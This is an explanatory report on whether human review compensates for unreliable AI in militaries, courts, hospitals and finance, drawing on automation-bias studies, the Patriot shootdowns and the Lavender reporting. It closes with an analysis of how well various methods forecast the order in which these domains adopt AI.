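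Even when each step is well checked, the whole job still needs testing, because the errors may not be independent and the checkers may catch fewer than their managers think. The bank could pick 200 applications at random, including ones the software rejected early, and have experienced staff redo them from the original documents. If 60% of the results were right, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, far too small for the true figure to plausibly be 95%.

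## Does a human reviewer make up for an unreliable model?

Institutions usually answer doubts about a model by promising that a person will check its output. A commander approves each strike that Maven helps prepare, a doctor signs the AI scribe's note, and in Los Angeles a judge has promised that human judges will make every decision. The promise lets an institution start using a system before testing it fully, and it keeps a person formally responsible. The EU's AI Act and US medical device law also treat some software more leniently when a person reviews, or could review, its output.

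Reviewers catch some errors, but in experiments they miss many and reject some correct answers. Whether a mediocre tool is worth adopting can depend on the share of its errors that reviewers catch.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to look at the evidence, including some that doesn't come from the model. The reviewer also needs enough skill to recognise a bad answer and the freedom to reject it. Doctors who have to justify overruling the software, but not accepting it, will probably overrule it less often.

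The formal power to reject a model's output doesn't ensure that a reviewer will catch its errors. Two US federal judges could have corrected the AI errors in their rulings before issuing them, but had to withdraw the rulings afterwards. At a congressional hearing in September, the AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that people who approve military decisions often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

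### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Most of the AI was older than today's chatbots, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI.

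Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. A positive number means that the combination did better:

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Adding AI therefore helped people, but on average the institution would have done better by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger. The second row for 2026 is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages.

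The averages conceal a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both results with AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
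| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People cut the AI's errors from 27 to 10 per 100 with the bird pictures, but raised them from 27 to 31 per 100 with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Review can therefore make up for an unreliable model if the reviewer is better at the task, but it may do harm once the model is better.

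These experiments aren't enough to justify removing human review from every strong model. They measure average performance, so they may miss a reviewer's value in preventing a rare disaster. Participants also often have only the information given to the AI, whereas a doctor can examine the patient.

### What happens when doctors get wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested for it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

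Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so including those who didn't may have made the measured effect smaller.

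GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones should err in far fewer than half of cases. The trial is still useful evidence of how doctors respond to a plausible wrong answer. But it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied good and bad AI advice together in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

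That is a large improvement on doctors alone. But the published counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have done better by always copying it. Sorting the decisions by whether the AI was right shows how they performed as its reviewers:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

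The doctors corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 cases where it was right. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards, and a stronger one would have left the doctors fewer errors to correct.

Citations made the doctors more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When doctors started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought the AI's sources didn't support it, but in only 8 of 23 where a source seemed to support the AI. A hospital that adds citations to help its doctors check the AI may therefore also make the AI's errors more convincing.

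Earlier trials with written cases also found that doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of GPT-4 in which doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with their usual resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but did not necessarily beat the AI alone.

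### Cadets and aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias in a security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after seeing advice that was randomly right or wrong and was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst.

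People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. They suggest that some familiarity with AI can increase reliance on it.

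Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These rates include the roughly half of trials in which the AI's advice was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. Adjusted to cover only trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

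The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, in which case it does not show that they distrusted AI far too much. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice ($236\times5\times\tfrac{4}{9}\approx524$), whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet.

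Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Reviewers should give more weight to a better-tested system, but they can do so only if someone has tested it and told them the results. The study was also a short online exercise, and cadets may be less calm in combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns

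During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about the Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that in the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired.

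This extra check failed too. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that this would amount to approving the shot, because the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on the F-18.

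The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews "were trained to trust the system's software". The system did well at its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

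Besides trust, the board blamed the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft, which "performed very poorly", and weak communication between air defence systems. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the Army bought the software, with too little contact between its users and the contractors. Better crews might not have been enough if the screens gave them little information they could use to question the computer.

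People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said human staff served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Officers knew that about 10% of the marks were errors, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Ynetnews reports that the military approved wide use of Lavender after it was right 90% of the time in a random sample, which is apparently where the 10%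 figure came from.

The Israeli military denies this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, according to The Washington Times (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how confident commanders needed to be to accept a target.

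RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the systems. Analysts can be ordered to verify every target and still spend very little time on each one. Records of how long each review took, what the analyst opened and how often analysts rejected a name would be much better evidence than the order.

If +972's account is right, the reviewers lacked information as well as time. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a militant. Giving reviewers even 20 minutes would add little if they looked only at Lavender's output.

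### How many reviewers would it take?

If a system makes $N$ recommendations a day and each needs $t$ hours of review, the number of people who must be working at any moment is

$$\frac{N\times t}{24}$$

Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 14 people working around the clock. The US campaign against Iran began at about that pace, and Kane and Chaudhry report that Maven has since reached 5,000 in a day.

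| Time for each review | People at work, 1,000 a day | People at work, 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Less than 1 | About 1 |
| 2 minutes | 1 to 2 | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 69 |

With eight-hour shifts, the bottom row requires 42 or 208 reviewers a day. That isn't many for a military whose targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000 staff, so shallow review at this pace is partly a staffing choice. The harder problems are finding enough skilled analysts, handling recommendations that arrive in bursts, and deciding what to do about a target that will move within 20 minutes. A complicated case may also take hours to review.

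Reviewing the output of civilian tools can also use up the time they save. In the Wisconsin trial, AI scribes saved clinicians about 22 minutes of documentation a day. A doctor who sees 22 patients a day would lose that saving by spending one more minute reading each note.

### Where review adds more

Human review works best when checking the model's work is much easier than doing it, as with looking up whether a cited case exists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify.

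Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors did this and still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong, so it doesn't remove automation bias. But it does show where the doctor and the AI disagree. In 219 of the study's 736 decisions, exactly one of them was right, and a hospital could send such disagreements to a second doctor. The first doctor still has to do the whole job, though, so the AI saves no work.

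A system that flags its low-confidence cases can save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases a day with 50 errors, and flags 100 cases that include 40 of them. Reviewing only the flagged cases for 20 minutes each takes 33 hours instead of 333, but reviewers would miss the other ten errors. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI sorted scans in a similar way, sending some to one radiologist and others to two. This approach depends on the system predicting which cases it will get wrong, and AI agents have improved little at that on one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used. Just displaying a confidence level may not help, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from it in 2024.

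Some studies in medicine have found little harm from automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples. Accuracy rose, and pathologists changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% in which they adopted an AI error. These are shares of all observations, though, so they don't show how often pathologists resisted the AI when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests they weren't copying the chatbot.

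### What happens when errors become rare?

If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day gets two or three with errors. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the reviewer gets one about every 20 working days. The Army general who asked for a study of the Patriot shootdowns described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people missed more errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

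A run of correct answers may be enough to make reviewers trust a model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

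Skill therefore gives some protection, but reviewers can lose their skills if they stop doing the work themselves. Hawley reports this problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Supervising an automated system can also take more expertise than running a manual one, yet after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut Patriot crews' training and used less experienced operators.

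A better model can even lead to more uncaught errors, if reviewers relax enough:

| Model's error rate | Share of errors reviewers catch | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100 |
| 2% | 30% | 140 |
| 0.5% | None | 50 |

These catch rates are only illustrative. As the bottom row shows, the problem doesn't last if models keep improving, because reviewers can't miss more errors than the model makes. The danger is greatest in between, when a model is good enough for people to stop checking but still makes errors that matter.

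An institution can test how well its reviewers catch the model's errors by planting known errors among the cases, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 50% and 70% of errors like those. The planted errors also give reviewers something to find. Staff have to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient or a commander. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd drug dose may still miss a plausible one.

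## Can the order in which domains adopt AI be forecast?

Good tests and careful reviewers take time to prepare, so it would help to know where institutions will use AI next. But the domain that adopts AI "first" can mean the one that starts using it first, the one that comes to depend on it first, or the one that goes furthest ahead of its evidence that AI is reliable. Finance came to depend on AI early and has good evidence for much of what it uses. Militaries depend on AI less but have gone furthest ahead of their public evidence, so a method that forecasts one of these orders correctly can get another backwards.

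Even which domain adopted AI first depends on what counts as AI. Illinois used statistical scores in parole decisions in the 1930s, about two decades before lenders began using credit scores. Among image recognition systems, mammography software reached US clinics almost 20 years before Maven reached war zones. Some judges and doctors were already using chatbots when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil.

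### Scoring tasks by what AI could do

The most common way to forecast AI adoption is to score tasks by their "exposure", meaning how much AI could help with them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024) rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, either alone or with extra software. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a model could speed up two of them alone and four more with extra software. The job scores 0.2 if the four are left out, 0.4 if each counts as half a task, and 0.6 if they count fully.

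These scores say what AI could do, so someone has to check them against what people use it for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used generative AI for. The table gives the share of the differences in use that each exposure score accounts for:

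| What the score counts | Between occupations | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only what a model could speed up alone | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| The same, plus half of what needs extra software | 40% | 34% |
| Everything, with or without extra software | 50% | 44% |

The best score therefore explains about half of the differences between occupations. Another measure, which compares the abilities a job needs with what AI can do, explained 53%.

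Exposure scores can miss large differences between domains. Researching laws and precedents and preparing medical documents have nearly the same score, which predicts that 27.8% of the workers who do each task will use AI for it. But 50.1% used it for the legal research and only 14.6% for the medical documents. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, regulation and fear of liability may hold back medical uses. That can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers also have to protect confidential information and can be sued. The survey may also have missed some health workers who use an AI scribe built into their record software but don't think of it as generative AI.

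Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that the task accounts for about 11% of the variation in use, and that including the worker raises this to 44%. It also notes that adoption varies widely between occupations with similar exposure to AI.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* compared exposure scores with how people use its model Claude. About 97% of the use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated feasible. But much of the work they rated feasible was not done with Claude. In computing and mathematical jobs, 94% of the work was rated feasible, while Claude covered only 33%. Authorising drug refills had the top rating but did not appear in Claude's data at all. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 33% leaves out other companies' models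 and gives only half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude.

Ranks matter more than amounts for forecasting an order, and exposure scores predict ranks better. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compared seven exposure measures with the use of Claude in 586 occupations. Their rank correlations with use were between 0.49 and 0.64, where 1 means a perfect match in order, while their ordinary correlations were between 0.22 and 0.36.

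### What the Census found

The scores also match the broad ranking of US industries by AI use, with office work above physical work. In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a related Census survey, information, professional services, education and finance lead nationally, while agriculture, transport and construction lag.

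Firm size matters about as much as industry. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found adoption rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

The survey covers businesses, so it can't be used to rank courts or militaries. The US task database behind most exposure scores also has no task ratings for military-specific jobs. Both the scores and the surveys put finance ahead of health care. Workers in finance reported more use of generative AI than workers in health care, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

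Asking businesses about their plans may forecast adoption as well as scoring their tasks does. At the start of 2025, around 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports. But the answers depend heavily on the question. Until late 2025 the Census asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot. Its survey had found adoption of 5% to 7%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the large gap between that result and surveys of workers to such differences in measurement.

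These methods can forecast where people will try AI, but they don't measure whether it works. A sector could reach 40% adoption with excellent evidence that the AI works or with none.

### Theories of how inventions spread

Everett Rogers studied how farmers, doctors and others take up new things. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962 and later editions), he argued that five attributes of an innovation decide how fast it spreads:

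- **Relative advantage:** how much better it seems than what people have now.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits their habits and values.
- **Complexity:** how hard it is to understand and use, which slows it down.
- **Trialability:** whether people can try it on a small scale.
- **Observability:** whether others can see the results.

An AI scribe does well on all five. A doctor can try it on one patient, it fits into an ordinary visit, and the draft note appears straight away. A risk score does worse, because a judge who follows it may never find out whether it helped.

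Rogers reported that the five attributes explained 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But the attributes depend on how adopters see an innovation, and researchers often asked them after they had decided whether to adopt it. People who already use a tool are likely to say it has advantages. A forecaster has to rate the attributes before adoption, which is harder.

The attributes in the theory describe what buyers can see, so tools with visible benefits and hidden errors should spread furthest ahead of the evidence for their reliability. AI scribes fit this prediction well. Buyers can see the time a scribe saves much more easily than a symptom it leaves out of a note, and most trials of scribes have measured convenience.

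In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that adoption of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a lot of organisational change, so few countries have them. Suicide bombing costs little, but some established armed groups never took it up because it didn't fit how they worked.

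GenAI.mil needed little money or change from its users, while Maven's targeting platform needed years of exercises in which soldiers reorganised their work. GenAI.mil had far more users within a year than Maven had after nine years. Horowitz's theory gets that order right. It is less informative about courts and banks, because he designed it to explain which militaries adopt an innovation, not which kinds of institution do.

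### Experts and crowds

Most public forecasts about AI predict what it will be able to do, not who will use it. These forecasts have been good over short periods and too cautious over longer ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results at the end of that year. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

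Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

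One of the forecasts Todd scored comes closer to measuring adoption, because it tracks what customers pay. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined \$90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed that by July. The combined figure doesn't show which customers are paying.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In early results, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of US work hours by 2030. That forecast covers adoption across the whole economy and won't resolve for years. Any attempts to forecast the order in which courts, hospitals,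 banks and militaries will adopt AI are not well known, so forecasters have no real record on this question.

### Does danger slow adoption?

Two groups of writers have each made a testable prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of it used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

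They give several reasons to expect this to continue. Testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will meet, regulators restrict dangerous uses, and organisations need time to change how they work. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organisations, which takes time.

Carchidi (2026) largely agrees in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute. He argues that unreliability keeps modern machine learning out of work where failure could hurt people, and that language models have mostly gone into lower-stakes uses. Some of his evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. He also quotes a National Academies report on how hard it is to get from 95% reliability to 99.99999999%, a standard that few people who now do dangerous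 work could meet.

Military use looks like a clear counterexample. Few tasks have higher stakes than choosing whom to bomb, yet the US put Maven into war zones within months, while it still made frequent mistakes, and later used it heavily against Iran.

Hospitals are also a problem for the prediction. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the first Epic Sepsis Model to show why adoption is slow. The case is good evidence that complex models fail unexpectedly. But hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before outsiders found its flaws, so the case is also an example of fast adoption in dangerous work.

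The view still has a good defence. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. They also insist on measuring how intensively people use AI. Maven's user count doesn't measure that, and people can take years to depend on a system they gained access to within months.

The prediction is about tasks rather than whole domains. Commanders still approve strikes, and the US has been slower to put target recognition on drones that steer themselves. Very few British financial firms let AI agents act with little human involvement, and very few of the US federal judges surveyed used AI to draft rulings. If "adoption" means letting AI decide alone, it has been slow in dangerous work, as predicted.

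The prediction holds if it is limited to AI that acts alone. Institutions have been slow to allow this where failure is dangerous, but they have often been quick to let AI influence people's decisions. The narrower prediction is less reassuring, because a person who approves a recommendation may not catch its errors.

Leaving out the military also removes the domain where the prediction does worst. The essay's argument about companies helps explain why: they neglect safety when other people bear the consequences, and regulation can end the resulting race by making companies bear them instead. Foreign civilians can rarely make a military bear the consequences of harming them. The essay draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which set off an arms race, and nuclear power, which many countries held back and whose accidents hurt the country that runs the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor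 (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean predictable.

### A hindcast of the four domains

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on events that have already happened. Here the question is whether some simple features of the four domains would have forecast which one went furthest ahead of its evidence:

| | Militaries | Courts | Hospitals | Finance |
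|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon errors show | Sometimes never, if nobody identifies the dead | Years, if ever | Hours for a false alarm, up to two years for a missed cancer | Seconds to weeks, but longer for loans |
| Who bears them | Mostly outsiders, sometimes soldiers | The parties to the case | Mostly patients, partly the hospital | Mostly the firm, except for safe borrowers it refuses |
| Pressure from rivals | Strong | Almost none | Mild | Strong |
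| Outside checks on the tools | Weak, and often secret | Weak, since appeals test rulings, not software | Strong for scan readers, weak for scribes | Strong for older models, weaker for generative AI |
| How easily people can verify an output | Hard | Easy for citations, hard for omissions | Hard without a recording or follow-up | Easy for forecasts, harder for written analysis |
| **Dependence on AI** | Growing quickly | Low in the US | Moderate | High |
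| **Furthest ahead of evidence** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |

Each feature suggests an order. For example, if institutions get ahead of their evidence because feedback is slow, courts should be furthest ahead and finance least. The prediction that danger slows adoption implies that militaries come last. Four domains make six pairs, so each explanation can be scored by how many pairs it puts in the right order. Guessing would get three right on average.

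| What is supposed to put a domain ahead of its evidence | Order it predicts | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback | Courts, militaries, hospitals, finance | 4 |
| Errors that fall on outsiders | Courts, militaries, hospitals, finance | 4 |
| Pressure from rivals | Militaries, finance, hospitals, courts | 4 |
| Weak outside checks | Militaries, courts, hospitals, finance | 5 |
| Outputs that are hard to verify | Militaries, hospitals, courts, finance | 6 |
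| Little danger if the system fails | Finance, courts, hospitals, militaries | 0 |

It is tempting to conclude that verification explains everything, but luck could easily produce this result. Four domains have 24 possible orders. If six unrelated predictors each produced a random order, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

$$1-\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^6\approx 22.5\%$$

The chance that at least one would get five or more pairs right is about 67%. Someone could also make the bottom row a perfect fit by reversing the explanation afterwards, perhaps arguing that dangerous work is more secret and so escapes testing. Allowing such reversals raises the chance of at least one perfect fit to about 41%.

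These calculations are generous to the explanations, because every ranking in the tables is a judgement made with the outcome already known. The order of courts and hospitals is especially doubtful. Hospitals come second because they use AI more routinely, often without good tests of its errors, but they also have far more evidence about it than courts do. If courts came second instead, weak outside checks would match the order of every pair and verification would match only five, so which explanation fits best depends on this one uncertain ranking.

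The first and last places in the order are more certain than those in the middle. Finance comes last under four of the six explanations, and militaries never rank below second on the five features in the first table. Rivalry can't explain the order alone, because it would put finance near the top. Trading firms compete fiercely and still back-test their models, since a firm with a bad model loses money to its rivals.

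The same features have the opposite effect on dependence. Quick feedback and easy verification let banks find out that their fraud filters worked, which made it safer to rely on them. Finance therefore became the most dependent of the four domains, while its use of AI stayed closest to what the evidence supported. So heavy dependence on AI isn't by itself a sign that an institution has been careless.

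Adding more domains would make luck a much weaker explanation. Six domains can be ordered in 720 ways, so the chance that at least one of six predictors would match the actual order perfectly by luck falls below 1%. Police forces and schools would be natural additions, as long as someone ranked them on the predictors before looking at how they use AI.

### Does paperwork come before decisions?

The order in which uses of AI spread within a domain looks easier to forecast. Most institutions have started by using generative AI for reading and writing, and left decisions until later. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers' most common uses were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Judges use AI for research far more than for drafting rulings, and doctors use it to summarise studies more than to help with diagnosis.

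The armed forces are a partial exception. They use chatbots mostly for office work, but within months of GenAI.mil's opening they were using Claude to help with the war against Iran.

Before generative AI, though, the order was reversed. Credit scores, bail scores, sepsis alerts and Maven all fed directly into important decisions at a time when machine learning could classify and predict but couldn't write a decent letter. "Paperwork first" therefore applies only to generative AI, and a forecaster who had learned the order from the 2010s would have got the 2020s wrong. Consistent with this, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that a job's exposure to older machine learning doesn't explain who uses generative AI, and that the recent change in what AI could do predicted use better than the level of exposure did.

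The rule is also weaker in some data. Bick and colleagues found that workers used AI for nearly equal shares of the medical documents task (14.6%) and ordering medical tests (14.3%). Those shares were about three times as high as for prescribing treatments (4.9%) or evaluating patients (4.2%).

Professions can also differ in whether they use AI for the same kind of paperwork. In Yu and Talwalkar's interviews, people in law, journalism and the public sector often used AI to gather and sort digital records, but those in medicine didn't necessarily do so. People in the other fields used AI to tailor messages, but people in law avoided doing this. The 16 interviews are enough to show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

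A safer rule is that institutions let AI prepare decisions well before they let it act alone. Most of the record fits this rule, for both older and newer AI, although credit scores and fraud filters have long decided simple cases automatically. In those uses, firms get quick feedback or have long records to test against. Firms' plans may again be the best evidence of what comes next. Few British financial firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments, or planned to within a year. If their plans prove as accurate as US firms' plans did in 2025, such use will still be uncommon in late 2027.

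### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. US programmes offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) treats the admission as a reason to doubt other warnings about AI and jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts the forecast as missed, as it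 does three of the four others it has settled. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how well forecasters do in general.

Hinton was right about which specialty would adopt AI first, since most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology. He was wrong to infer that radiology would come to depend on AI, and then that AI would replace radiologists. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital that can read scans more cheaply may order more of them. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do, but they still read the scans.

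Acting on a wrong forecast can also do harm. A radiologist takes many years to train, so a country that had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training them would now have too few and no quick way to make up the shortage.
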